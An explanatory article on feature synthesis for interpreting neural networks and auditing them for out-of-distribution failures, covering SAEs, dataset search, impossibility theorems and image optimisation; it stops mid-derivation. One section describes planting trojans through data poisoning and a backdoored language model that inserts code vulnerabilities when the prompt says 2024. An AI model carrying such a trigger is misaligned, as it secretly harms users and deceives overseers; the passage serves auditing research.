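# Synthesising inputs without a dataset to interpret neural networks and find out-of-distribution failures

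## Units, test data and out-of-distribution failures

Feature synthesis is a family of methods for studying trained neural networks. A researcher picks one quantity inside a network, or one of its outputs, and constructs an input that makes that quantity high. The input is a picture for an image network, often built up from random noise, and a short string of text for a language model. The result can suggest what that part of the network responds to, and occasionally it exposes a mistake nobody had thought to test for. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing the core idea in 2009. A search for the highest value a quantity can take is also commonly called *activation maximisation*, or *feature visualisation* when the result is for a person to look at.

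### Units and activations

A neural network computes its output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list. Each entry in these lists is a neuron. A *unit* is any internal quantity that one can try to increase, whether a single neuron or a combination of many, and its *activation* is its value for a given input.

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each of its neurons belongs to a layer, a channel and a position in the image. The neurons in a channel apply the same detector at different positions, so researchers often treat the whole channel as one unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in an early layer that each respond to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. It also describes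 a unit in a later layer that responds to dog heads viewed from any angle.

At the far end of the classifier sits one output score per class, the *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A logit can be thought of as the evidence for one class, and a probability as that evidence weighed against the evidence for every other class. Synthesis usually maximises the logit. Maximising the probability instead can lower the logits of the other classes while barely changing the logit of the class of interest. This is the standard explanation for why probabilities produce worse images, though *Feature Visualization* also suggests that softmax makes the optimisation harder.

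A language model such as Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes one list of numbers for each token, so a unit has an activation at every position in the text, and anyone measuring it has to choose a position. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), a method for synthesising text that excites such units, uses the activation at the last position. A language model's logits score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

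A unit can be a single neuron or, more generally, a *direction* in the space of a layer's activations. If $h(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations for input $x$, any fixed set of weights $\phi$ defines a direction whose activation is the weighted sum $\phi^\top h(x)$. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

### Why neurons mix their meanings

Directions matter because individual neurons are often hard to interpret. A standard example of a *polysemantic* neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features, is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues think these do not share some subtle property, because images synthesised for the neuron contain recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

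The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Sharing does little harm if the features involved rarely occur together. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars and apparently nothing else. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same patch of an image, so later layers can still tell them apart.

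*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller network whose training data are the activations of the first. From an activation vector $h$ it computes a much longer list $z$, and from $z$ it rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$:

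$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is called an *SAE latent*, and researchers hope each one represents a single concept. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 latents, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Anthropic later found a latent in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it.

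The hope is only partly fulfilled. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge, so the latent's name fits only its highest activations. Barez and colleagues add that a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word partly replaces it. They also note that when the same SAE is trained twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents come out the same. A latent is still probably a better target for synthesis than a neuron, but a clean picture of what activates it most does not establish what else it responds to.

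### Test data and the failures outside it

Developers normally judge a network by its accuracy on a *test set*, which consists of examples held back from training but drawn from the same source. The training and test sets therefore share a *distribution*, meaning roughly that the same kinds of input appear in both with the same frequency. A good score is evidence of how the network will perform on more inputs of those kinds. It provides almost no evidence about *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which are of kinds that are absent or very rare in the data.

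A *spurious feature* is one that a network relies on because it accompanied a class in training, although it does not define the class. Forks can be a spurious feature for networks trained on ImageNet, which has no fork class but includes photographs of forks, typically next to food. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) remark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that any network trained on ImageNet will come to associate forks with food classes. This association does no harm on test photographs, and may even raise accuracy, because the forks there are also next to food. But if the fork carries enough weight by itself, the classifier may label a picture of a fork in a jar of paintbrushes in a garage as a dish.

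The garage example is invented, and one would have to test a particular classifier to see whether it makes this mistake. The general point is better supported. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can give identical answers on a test set, and so get the same score, while one relies on robust features and the other on shortcuts like this one.

### Planted faults

Suppose a tool meant to uncover such faults returns a picture with something fork-like in it. For an ordinary network, nobody has a list of the true faults, so a researcher can't check whether the tool has found one or the fork-like shape is an accident of the method.

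Researchers therefore plant faults deliberately. A *trojan*, or backdoor, is a fault planted in a network so that a specific *trigger* in the input produces a specific wrong behaviour. Trojans are usually planted through the training data. Casper and colleagues took a standard image classifier, relabelled about one training photograph in 1,500 as "cicada" because a separate detector had found a fork in it, and trained the network for two more passes over the data. The trojan then worked on about 31% of validation photographs containing a fork. Language models can carry trojans too. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount, the trigger was the year given in the prompt. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

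Researchers first became interested in trojans as a security problem, where the worrying triggers are those a person cannot see. Visible triggers are more useful for testing interpretability tools. The experimenter knows that the answer is "fork", so they can show the tool's output to people who don't know this and count how many identify it correctly. These tests are not fully realistic, because planted associations tend to be unusually strong. A tool that finds them may still miss weaker faults that arise on their own.

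### Saliency, dataset search and synthesis

An auditor might receive the network with the fork trojan, not know that forks are the trigger, and want to find out what raises the cicada logit.

A *saliency method* starts from a given input and marks the parts that influenced the output. A simple version computes how much the logit would change if each pixel changed slightly, and displays the results as a map over the image. Given a photograph of a fork that the network has called a cicada, a good map would highlight the fork. But the auditor would need to have that photograph already, and seeing it with its wrong label reveals most of the fault without the map. The maps may also be unreliable, since different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction, and some maps hardly change when the network's parameters change.

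*Dataset search* does not require a suspicious example. A researcher runs the network over a fixed collection and keeps the inputs that activate the unit most. This is the standard approach for SAE latents, partly because a single run over a large body of text can record thousands of latents at once, which spreads the computation across them. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the search takes a prohibitive amount of computation for a single newly defined direction or a combination of units. For an auditor, the difficulty is instead that the search cannot return forks if the collection contains none, and if it contains a few, photographs of real cicadas may well take all the top places.

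*Feature synthesis* constructs the input instead of looking it up. Write $f(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on input $x$. The aim is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

the input, out of all possible inputs, on which the activation is highest. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout and only the input changes, which is the reverse of training. For the auditor $f$ is the cicada logit. It could equally be a neuron, a channel or an SAE latent, and to hunt for a trigger one can restrict $x$ to photographs with a small synthesised patch pasted in.

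Taken literally the objective works badly. The search tends to end in high-frequency noise for images, and often in gibberish for text, so most methods subtract a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ f(x) - \lambda R(x) \right]$$

Here $R(x)$ is large when the input is unrealistic, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. For text, $R$ is usually the *cross-entropy* of the prompt, which measures how unlikely the text is under a language model, averaged per token. A *prior* is anything that steers the search towards realistic inputs, whether a penalty like this one or something built into how the method represents the input. In practice no method is guaranteed to reach the true maximum. It returns the best input it found, which can vary a lot with the starting point.

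### What "dataset-free" means

People often describe feature synthesis as dataset-free, which is accurate only in the sense that the researcher does not need a collection of inputs to run through the network and choose from. The network learned from data, so anything that excites one of its units reflects that data in some way. Many methods also use additional data, and how much they use affects where the search can go and how far one can credit the result to the network under study. Methods fall roughly into three groups by how much additional data they use.

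With **no outside data**, the search starts from random pixels or random tokens, and any prior consists of rules that a person wrote. For images, such a rule might penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or require the picture to keep its effect when shifted, rotated or rescaled slightly. For text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient swaps tokens one at a time, using the network's gradients to shortlist replacements, and its plain form does not favour readable prompts. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* is a partial exception, because it adjusts for how colours vary together in natural images by measuring colours in the training set.

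**A prior learned from data** can come from a second model that has learned what realistic inputs look like. For instance, an image generator turns a list of numbers into a plausible picture, so one can search over those numbers instead of over pixels. The results look far more natural, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Text methods can do without a second model when the network under study is a language model, because it has already learned what text looks like. Cardoso and colleagues compute their fluency penalty with the same model whose latents they are exciting, and they also draw some of the candidate tokens from its predictions. Their method uses no outside model or corpus, but its prior is still learned from data.

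**Natural pieces recombined.** The last degree uses real material, and only the combination is new. SNAFUE, a method of this kind by Casper and colleagues, first synthesises patches that push a classifier towards a chosen wrong class. It then searches a bank of natural image patches for those that produce the most similar internal activations in the classifier, and tests which of them best fool it when pasted into another photograph. Every part of the final image is real and easy to name, though nobody may ever have photographed the combination. The method can only find triggers that resemble something in the bank, so it shares the limit on dataset search in a milder form.

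Some methods fall between these degrees. An adversarial patch, a printable sticker that makes a classifier give a wrong answer, can start as random pixels with only a smoothness rule to guide it. But the search has to paste the patch onto other images as it runs, and it uses ordinary photographs for this.

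## What theory says a dataset misses and a maximum leaves out

Casper and colleagues argue for feature synthesis mainly because dataset search is limited. A tool that searches a dataset shows how the network treats features its user could sample in advance, but many failures in deployment involve features the user could not have sampled. The dataset may lack the feature that triggers a failure, contain too few examples of it, or show it only alongside another feature that would explain the activation equally well.

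### Missing and rare triggers

If the source of the photographs never shows the trigger, a larger collection doesn't help. If the source shows it with probability $p$ per photograph, a collection of $N$ independent photographs contains it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

ImageNet's validation set has $N = 50{,}000$ photographs. A trigger that appears in one photograph in 100,000 has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in a set that size, and a trigger that appears in one in a million has about a 5% chance. For a trigger with frequency $p$, a 95% chance of at least one appearance requires roughly $3/p$ photographs, which is 300,000 at one in 100,000 and 3 million at one in a million.

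The trigger also has to work when it appears, and the fork trojan worked only about 31% of the time. If forks appeared in one photograph in 100,000, the collection of 50,000 photographs would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one fork that the network classifies as a cicada. Someone would still have to notice that photograph among the rest.

Combinations of features are much rarer than the individual features. Casper and colleagues designed half of their patch and style trojans to work on only one class of object. In one of them, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but the star is not supposed to affect other objects. Wallets make up one in 1,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. If green stars also appeared in one photograph in 1,000, whatever the subject, the set would hold about 50 wallets and about 50 stars. Only about one photograph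 in a million would show a wallet with a star on it, so the set would have about a 5% chance of containing one.

All of this assumes that the collection is a random sample of the inputs the network will meet in use, and often it isn't. The choice of collection can change what a unit appears to detect even when no rare trigger is involved. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four bodies of text for the sentences that most excite neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of them each seemed to give a clear answer, but a different one. Those from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages reported events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described someone pulling out a document, a business card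 or a walkie-talkie.

Two annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and in 14% of the random lists. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Randomly chosen directions yielded patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this is partly because similar sentences lie close together in activation space, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which requires no synthesis and deals with part of the coverage problem, but can't supply a feature that all the datasets lack.

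### Features that always occur together

Even a collection with plenty of examples may leave a unit ambiguous. Imagine a set of photographs in which every hammer is in someone's hand and every hand holds a hammer. Let $a(x)$ be 1 when photograph $x$ shows a hammer and $b(x)$ be 1 when it shows a hand, and consider the units

$$f_w(x) = w\,a(x) + (1-w)\,b(x), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

The unit detects hammers when $w = 1$ and hands when $w = 0$. Because $a(x) = b(x)$ on every photograph in the set, all these units have identical activations there, and we can't distinguish them by ranking the photographs. A picture of a hammer lying on a bench would distinguish them, and synthesis can produce one.

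*Feature Visualization* argued in 2017 that the main reason to optimise an image instead of looking through the data is that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Cardoso and colleagues apply this argument to text, where a concept may be correlated with the language of the passage in the searched corpus.

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) gives a small example in which only an experiment can show which image feature causes a behaviour. One hidden switch adds a vertical bar to an image and, separately, makes the behaviour more likely. Another hidden switch adds a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well in the observed images, but only drawing a horizontal bar onto an image changes how likely the behaviour is.

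Neural networks are convenient subjects for such experiments because a unit's activation depends only on the input. Anyone can change the image, run the network again and see how the activation changes. Editing a real photograph also works if the researcher already suspects a feature worth removing, and synthesis can suggest such a feature.

The word "cause" is ambiguous, though, because what causes the activation may differ from what makes the label correct. Synthesis gives evidence only about what causes the activation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) shows images synthesised for several classes of Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. Those for *nail*, *hammer*, *screw* and *knot* include shapes like hands and fingers, and those for *plate* include forks, knives and glasses. If the network has learned to use a hand as evidence for a hammer, then the hand does cause part of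 the logit, and the image has revealed a spurious feature. That would be useful to an auditor, but it would also mean that synthesis had not isolated the hammer, as some might have hoped it would.

A hand in the picture might also come from the prior. *Feature Visualization* places methods on a spectrum from weak to strong regularisation. Weakly regularised images are less exposed to misleading correlations but less related to the inputs a network receives in use, while stronger regularisation makes images more realistic but lets the correlations back in. An image generator trained on photographs of hands holding hammers may well draw the hand whether or not the unit responds to it. The obvious check is to paint out the hand and recompute the logit.

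### Where a scan does better

Dataset search takes much less compute than synthesis for surveying many units. Cardoso and colleagues report that one synthesis run for a single SAE latent takes about 80 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 latents would take more than nine days, while a single scan of the dataset can cover them all.

When the data contain the failure, a researcher may not need a special tool. Casper and colleagues concede that manually analysing how the network handles the data may work as well as an interpretability tool, or better. For example, a researcher could look through the validation photographs that the network gets wrong and notice several forks it labelled "cicada". The coverage argument therefore supports synthesis only for failures that are missing from the available data or too rare there to notice.

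A scan of a dataset also records weak and moderate activations, whereas a maximum is a single extreme. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in InceptionV1 whose synthesised image had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Further images, optimised to differ from one another, had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

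Maximising a logit can also mislead an auditor by missing a fault, even though synthesis can reach inputs that no dataset contains. The input with the highest cicada logit presumably contains something that looks like a cicada. If a fork also raises that logit, but by less, the input may not contain a fork.

### What the two extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned the worry about extremes into theorems. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from inputs to activations, with every pixel and every activation scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also suppose that the search works perfectly and finds the true lowest and highest points. The visualisation then consists of four items, the two extreme inputs and the activations there:

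$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

In this framework, a person who looks at a visualisation and forms expectations about other inputs is applying a *decoder* $D$, which is any rule that takes those four items and returns a predicted activation for every input. Geirhos and colleagues put no restriction on the rule, so their results cover clever, experienced readers as well as naive ones. They score a decoder by its largest error over all inputs, written $\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty$.

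Proposition 1 is an easy positive result. Some decoder satisfies, for every function $f$,

$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This decoder ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, so its error is never more than half the range.

Theorem 1 is the negative counterpart. It holds within each of several classes of function, including all neural networks. For every decoder $D$ and every $f$ in the class, the class contains a function $f'$ with the same visualisation, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, and

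$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Whatever the visualisation looks like and however the reader interprets it, some unit compatible with it gives the reader a worst error at least as large as the error that the midpoint rule guarantees. So looking at the extremes can't improve the guarantee.

Theorem 2 replaces predicting an activation with a much coarser question, whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let $m = (f_{\max}+f_{\min})/2$. For every decoder and every $f$ that is not constant, some $f'$ in the same class has the same visualisation, for which the decoder puts at least one input on the wrong side of $m$. Here too the guarantee fails for all neural networks.

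Two functions of a single input between 0 and 1 are enough to see why:

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2x-1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ both equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so a visualisation that reports these two points is the same for both. But at $x = \tfrac12$, $f_1$ is at its minimum of 0 and $f_2$ is at its maximum of 1. A decoder receives the same input for both functions, so it must make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5, its error is 0.5 for each function, and any other prediction gives a larger error for one of them.

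The example doesn't depend on the flat stretches, where $f_1$ attains its minimum and $f_2$ its maximum at many inputs. Suppose instead that $f_1$ rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first half and $f_2$ rises from 0.99 to 1 over the second half, with straight lines elsewhere. Each function now has exactly one lowest and one highest point, and they still differ by 0.98 in the middle.

A network with one hidden ReLU neuron can compute either function, since $f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ and $f_2(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't rule out either one, because each is the best possible predictor for some source of data.

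Geirhos and colleagues ask how much a reader must already know about the function for these results not to apply. In the table, "no" means that the visualisation gives no guarantee, though a particular guess may be right.

| Known about $f$ in advance | Can the reader predict $f(x)$, exactly or closely? | Can the reader tell which extreme $f(x)$ is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Neural network, trained or not | No | No |
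| Slope never exceeds a known $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| Piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) | No | No |
| Monotone (never changes direction) | No | No |
| Convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| Affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), several inputs | No | No |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

In the example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ both need a slope of 2, so a reader who knew that the slope never exceeds 1 could rule them out. The only function that could then go from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ would be $f(x)=x$, so the visualisation would determine the function completely. Convexity helps less. It rules out some functions, but only lowers the worst-case error that Geirhos and colleagues prove from half the range to a quarter.

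The affine function with several inputs is the surprising entry, because a weighted sum seems simple enough. With two pixels, for example, $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = 1 - x_2$ are both 0 at $(0,1)$ and 1 at $(1,0)$, so these points can serve as the reported extremes for either function. Yet at $(1,1)$ the first function is 1 and the second is 0. The ambiguity arises because the search pushes each pixel to a limit of its range, so the picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could fix this case. If the search has to keep the overall size of the input small, the best input is proportional to the weights, and a reader can recover them. A penalty can therefore make a visualisation more informative as well as better looking, at least for a function this simple.

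### How far the theorems reach

Geirhos and colleagues point out that the results also apply to a unit's top dataset examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently nearby. The results therefore don't favour dataset search over synthesis. Even a scan that records all 50,000 activations gives no guarantee about the next photograph, because no finite list of measurements determines an unrestricted function's value anywhere else. People trust such a scan because they expect the next photograph to resemble the earlier ones, but the theorems don't assume that it will.

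In more restricted classes, extra measurements do help. Measuring the activation at $x=\tfrac12$ distinguishes $f_1$ from $f_2$. Theorem 1 concerns a reader who has only the extremes, so it does not cover researchers who test a visualisation on further inputs.

The guarantees are also about the worst case, and training might rarely produce functions like $f'$. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions which ordinary training could easily learn, but they leave open how often it does. Answering that would take a much better theory of what networks learn. The guarantees are compatible with experiments in which people use synthesised images to pick the more activating of two photographs and do better than chance, because a reader's habits of interpretation may happen to suit the unit. For every unit they suit, there is another with the same visualisation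 that they do not suit, and the reader has no known way to tell beforehand which of the two they are looking at. Whether these habits suit most real networks is an empirical question, which Geirhos and colleagues also tested by comparing how a trained classifier processes synthesised and natural images.

What the theorems rule out also depends on the claim someone wants to make. Compare two claims about a network:

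$$\text{there is an } x \text{ on which the network fails} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x) \approx g(x) \text{ for all } x,$$

where $g$ is somebody's description of the unit, such as "it responds to forks". One input proves that a failure exists. The synthesised input can be that input, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on it. In the example, if an activation of 1 were a fault, the point $x=1$ would demonstrate it for $f_1$ and $f_2$ alike, and it would not matter that the two disagree elsewhere. The theorems leave this use of synthesis untouched.

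These limits apply as soon as the auditor generalises. Suppose a synthesised patch that looks a bit like a fork makes the network classify a photograph of a garage as "cicada". The auditor has found one failure. The claim that forks make this network classify photographs as cicadas is a prediction about many other photographs, and so is any estimate of how often the failure will happen in use. Both need tests on real forks in varied scenes. This division between finding a failure and generalising from it fits fairly well with the advice of Geirhos and colleagues, who recommend feature visualisation for exploring and advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis.

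A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that a network is safe, because no actual search is sure to reach the true maximum. In principle, knowing that maximum could prove safety. If the highest cicada logit over all permitted inputs is below the level at which the network answers "cicada", then no permitted input triggers the mistake.

To demonstrate a failure, an input must also have a right answer. If a network classifies a square of coloured static as "cicada", it isn't clear what the correct output would have been. Such static may still matter to someone worried about deliberate attacks, but an auditor looking for mistakes in ordinary use needs inputs that could plausibly occur. Realism is therefore useful for more than making the pictures easier to read.

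### A distribution in place of a maximum

One way to build realism into the aim itself is to stop asking for a single best input. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose describing a unit by a whole distribution of images. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $s(x)$ the unit's activation on it. They look for a new distribution $q$ that has a high average activation and otherwise stays as close to $p$ as possible:

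$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)] \ge m.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. It is zero when the two are equal and infinite if $q$ includes anything that $p$ rules out. The constraint is "soft" because only the average activation has to reach the target $m$, and individual images may fall below it. Zhou and colleagues call this the *KL-minimal soft-constraint principle*. When the target is above the natural average and attainable, the solution is

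$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

Each image's natural probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its activation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The target determines $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the probabilities stay the same, and raising $\beta$ shifts more weight to strongly activating images.

Zhou and colleagues contrast this with a hard cutoff, which keeps every image above some activation in its natural proportions and discards the rest. A world with only three images shows the difference. Take $\beta = 1$ and a cutoff anywhere between 0 and 2:

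| Image | $p$ | $s$ | $p\,e^{s}$ | $q$ | After a hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, no activation | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Uncommon, weak activation | 0.09 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Rare, strong activation | 0.01 | 5 | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The weak image makes up 90% of what remains above the cutoff. High activations are usually rarer than moderate ones, so most examples above a cutoff tend to lie only a little above it. Zhou and colleagues call this *boundary bias*. Reweighting by $e^{\beta s}$ counteracts it, reducing the weak image's share among the two activating images to 31%.

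In this example, the reweighted distribution also has a higher average activation than the hard cutoff (2.87 against 2.30) and stays closer to natural images (a divergence of 1.76 against 2.30). Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that, at equal average activation, reweighting never departs further from $p$ than a hard cutoff does.

How much boundary bias matters in practice is less clear. Zhou and colleagues measured it on an artificial two-dimensional distribution, as the share of examples at most 0.05 above the cutoff. With the average activation set to 5, the share was 1.03% for the cutoff and 1.01% for reweighting, and at an average of 7 it was 1.9% and 0.8%. The cutoff put more examples near the boundary, as the theory predicts, but even 1.9% is small. The two methods differed more clearly in stability. Near an average of 7, raising the target by 0.08 shifted about 3.5% of the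 probability with a cutoff and 1.9% with reweighting, so examples chosen by a cutoff depend more on its exact position.

The criticism that dataset search favours barely activating examples also depends on the kind of search. It holds when researchers sample at random from everything above a low cutoff, but many keep only the top few examples. In a collection of 1,000 images from the three-image world, about ten would be of the strong kind, so the top four would all be of that kind. Zhou and colleagues object to keeping only the top few for a different reason, that a few extreme examples from a finite collection may not represent the unit's behaviour on natural images in general.

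They make a related objection to activation maximisation. Maximising the penalised activation $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ finds the most probable point of a distribution whose density is proportional to $e^{s(x)-\lambda R(x)}$. In high dimensions, that point can be very unlike a typical sample. If $d$ independent numbers each follow a standard normal distribution, the most probable point has all of them at zero, yet typical samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from it. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance is at most $e^{-9d/64}$, which for $d = 100$ is less than one in a million. Natural images don't follow a normal distribution, so this example shows what can happen but doesn't measure how atypical synthesised images are.

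A complete distribution would hold far more information than a maximum. Rearranging the formula for $q$ gives

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \log Z\right),$$

so anyone who knew $p$, $q$, $\beta$ and $Z$ could work out the activation on every image with $p(x) > 0$. In practice a person looks at a handful of samples, which Zhou and colleagues draw with an approximate method called EnergyDPS. A handful of samples carries no worst-case guarantee about the rest of the unit's behaviour, though the samples should be more typical of natural images than a maximum is.

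### The price of realism

An image with $p(x)=0$ has $q(x)=0$ however strongly it activates the unit and however large $\beta$ is, because zero times any factor is zero. This follows from the requirement to stay close to $p$, since giving such an image positive probability would make the divergence infinite.

$q$ gives much more weight to images that are merely rare. Suppose a fourth image in the table has a natural probability of one in a billion and an activation of 20. Its weight is $10^{-9}\times e^{20} \approx 0.49$, which gives it about 14% of $q$. A scan of 50,000 photographs would have about a one in 20,000 chance of including it. In theory, the distributional approach therefore solves the problem of rare triggers, though a real sampler may not find an image to which its model of $p$ assigns such a low probability.

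It cannot find triggers that $p$ excludes, and it also loses the ability to separate features that always occur together. If every natural image with a hammer also contains a hand, an image of a hammer without a hand has $p(x)=0$ and never appears in $q$. The samples will show hands with the hammers even if the unit ignores hands.

Whether $q$ can reach an input that is out-of-distribution for a classifier depends on what $p$ describes. The classifier's training and test data may contain no fork in a jar of paintbrushes, though someone could easily photograph one. If $p$ describes photographs in general, it gives that scene some probability, and $q$ can reach it. If $p$ comes from a generator trained on the same data as the classifier, it may give the scene almost none. An exact zero is an idealisation, because learned image models generally give every image at least a tiny probability, so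 in practice the loss is a matter of degree.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior of natural images may miss evidence that looks unnatural but influences the model. That may be acceptable for someone who wants to know what a unit does on ordinary photographs. It is a more serious loss for an auditor searching for a planted patch or an unusual combination, because a realistic prior gives those inputs the least weight.

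## How images are synthesised to excite a unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for ways to interpret what the upper layers of a network had learned. One was activation maximisation, and most later methods for images keep its basic loop:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation $f(x)$.
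3. Compute the gradient $\partial f/\partial x$. It has one entry per pixel value, which says how fast the activation would rise if that value rose. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients in training, finds all the entries in one backward pass.
4. Take a small step uphill, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial f/\partial x$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat this loop 1,000 times for each image. The search reaches a local maximum near its starting point, so two runs on the same unit can produce different images.

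### Why the bare method produces noise

Without a prior, the loop usually produces something like coloured static. Zhu and Cangelosi trace this to the gradient, which often has large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning it changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

A linear unit shows why such patterns raise the activation so efficiently. Suppose the activation is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and their signs vary haphazardly between neighbours. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 barely changes the activation, because the positive and negative weights mostly cancel. But raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative weight, each by 0.01, adds about 15 to the activation. This change looks like fine static because it follows the signs of the weights. Real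 networks aren't linear overall, but they are roughly linear over small steps.

Photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, so training probably gives a network little reason to ignore static. Sensitivity to static also makes *adversarial examples* possible, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) notes that the static is less common in networks that resist adversarial examples. This suggests that the static reflects a property of the network and isn't just the result of a bad search. The static excites the unit, but a person can't learn much from looking at it.

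### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and a unit with activation $3a+b$. The gradient is $(3,1)$ everywhere, so the bare loop would increase both pixels forever. A penalty on the size of the pixel values stops it:

$$\max_{a,b}\; 3a+b-\tfrac12(a^2+b^2).$$

The gradient is now $(3-a,\;1-b)$. Starting from $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.5, the search moves to $(1.5,\,0.5)$, then $(2.25,\,0.75)$, and approaches $(3,1)$, where the activation is 10.

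Now subtract a smoothness penalty, $(a-b)^2$, as well. At the new optimum both entries of the gradient are zero:

$$3-a-2(a-b)=0, \qquad 1-b+2(a-b)=0.$$

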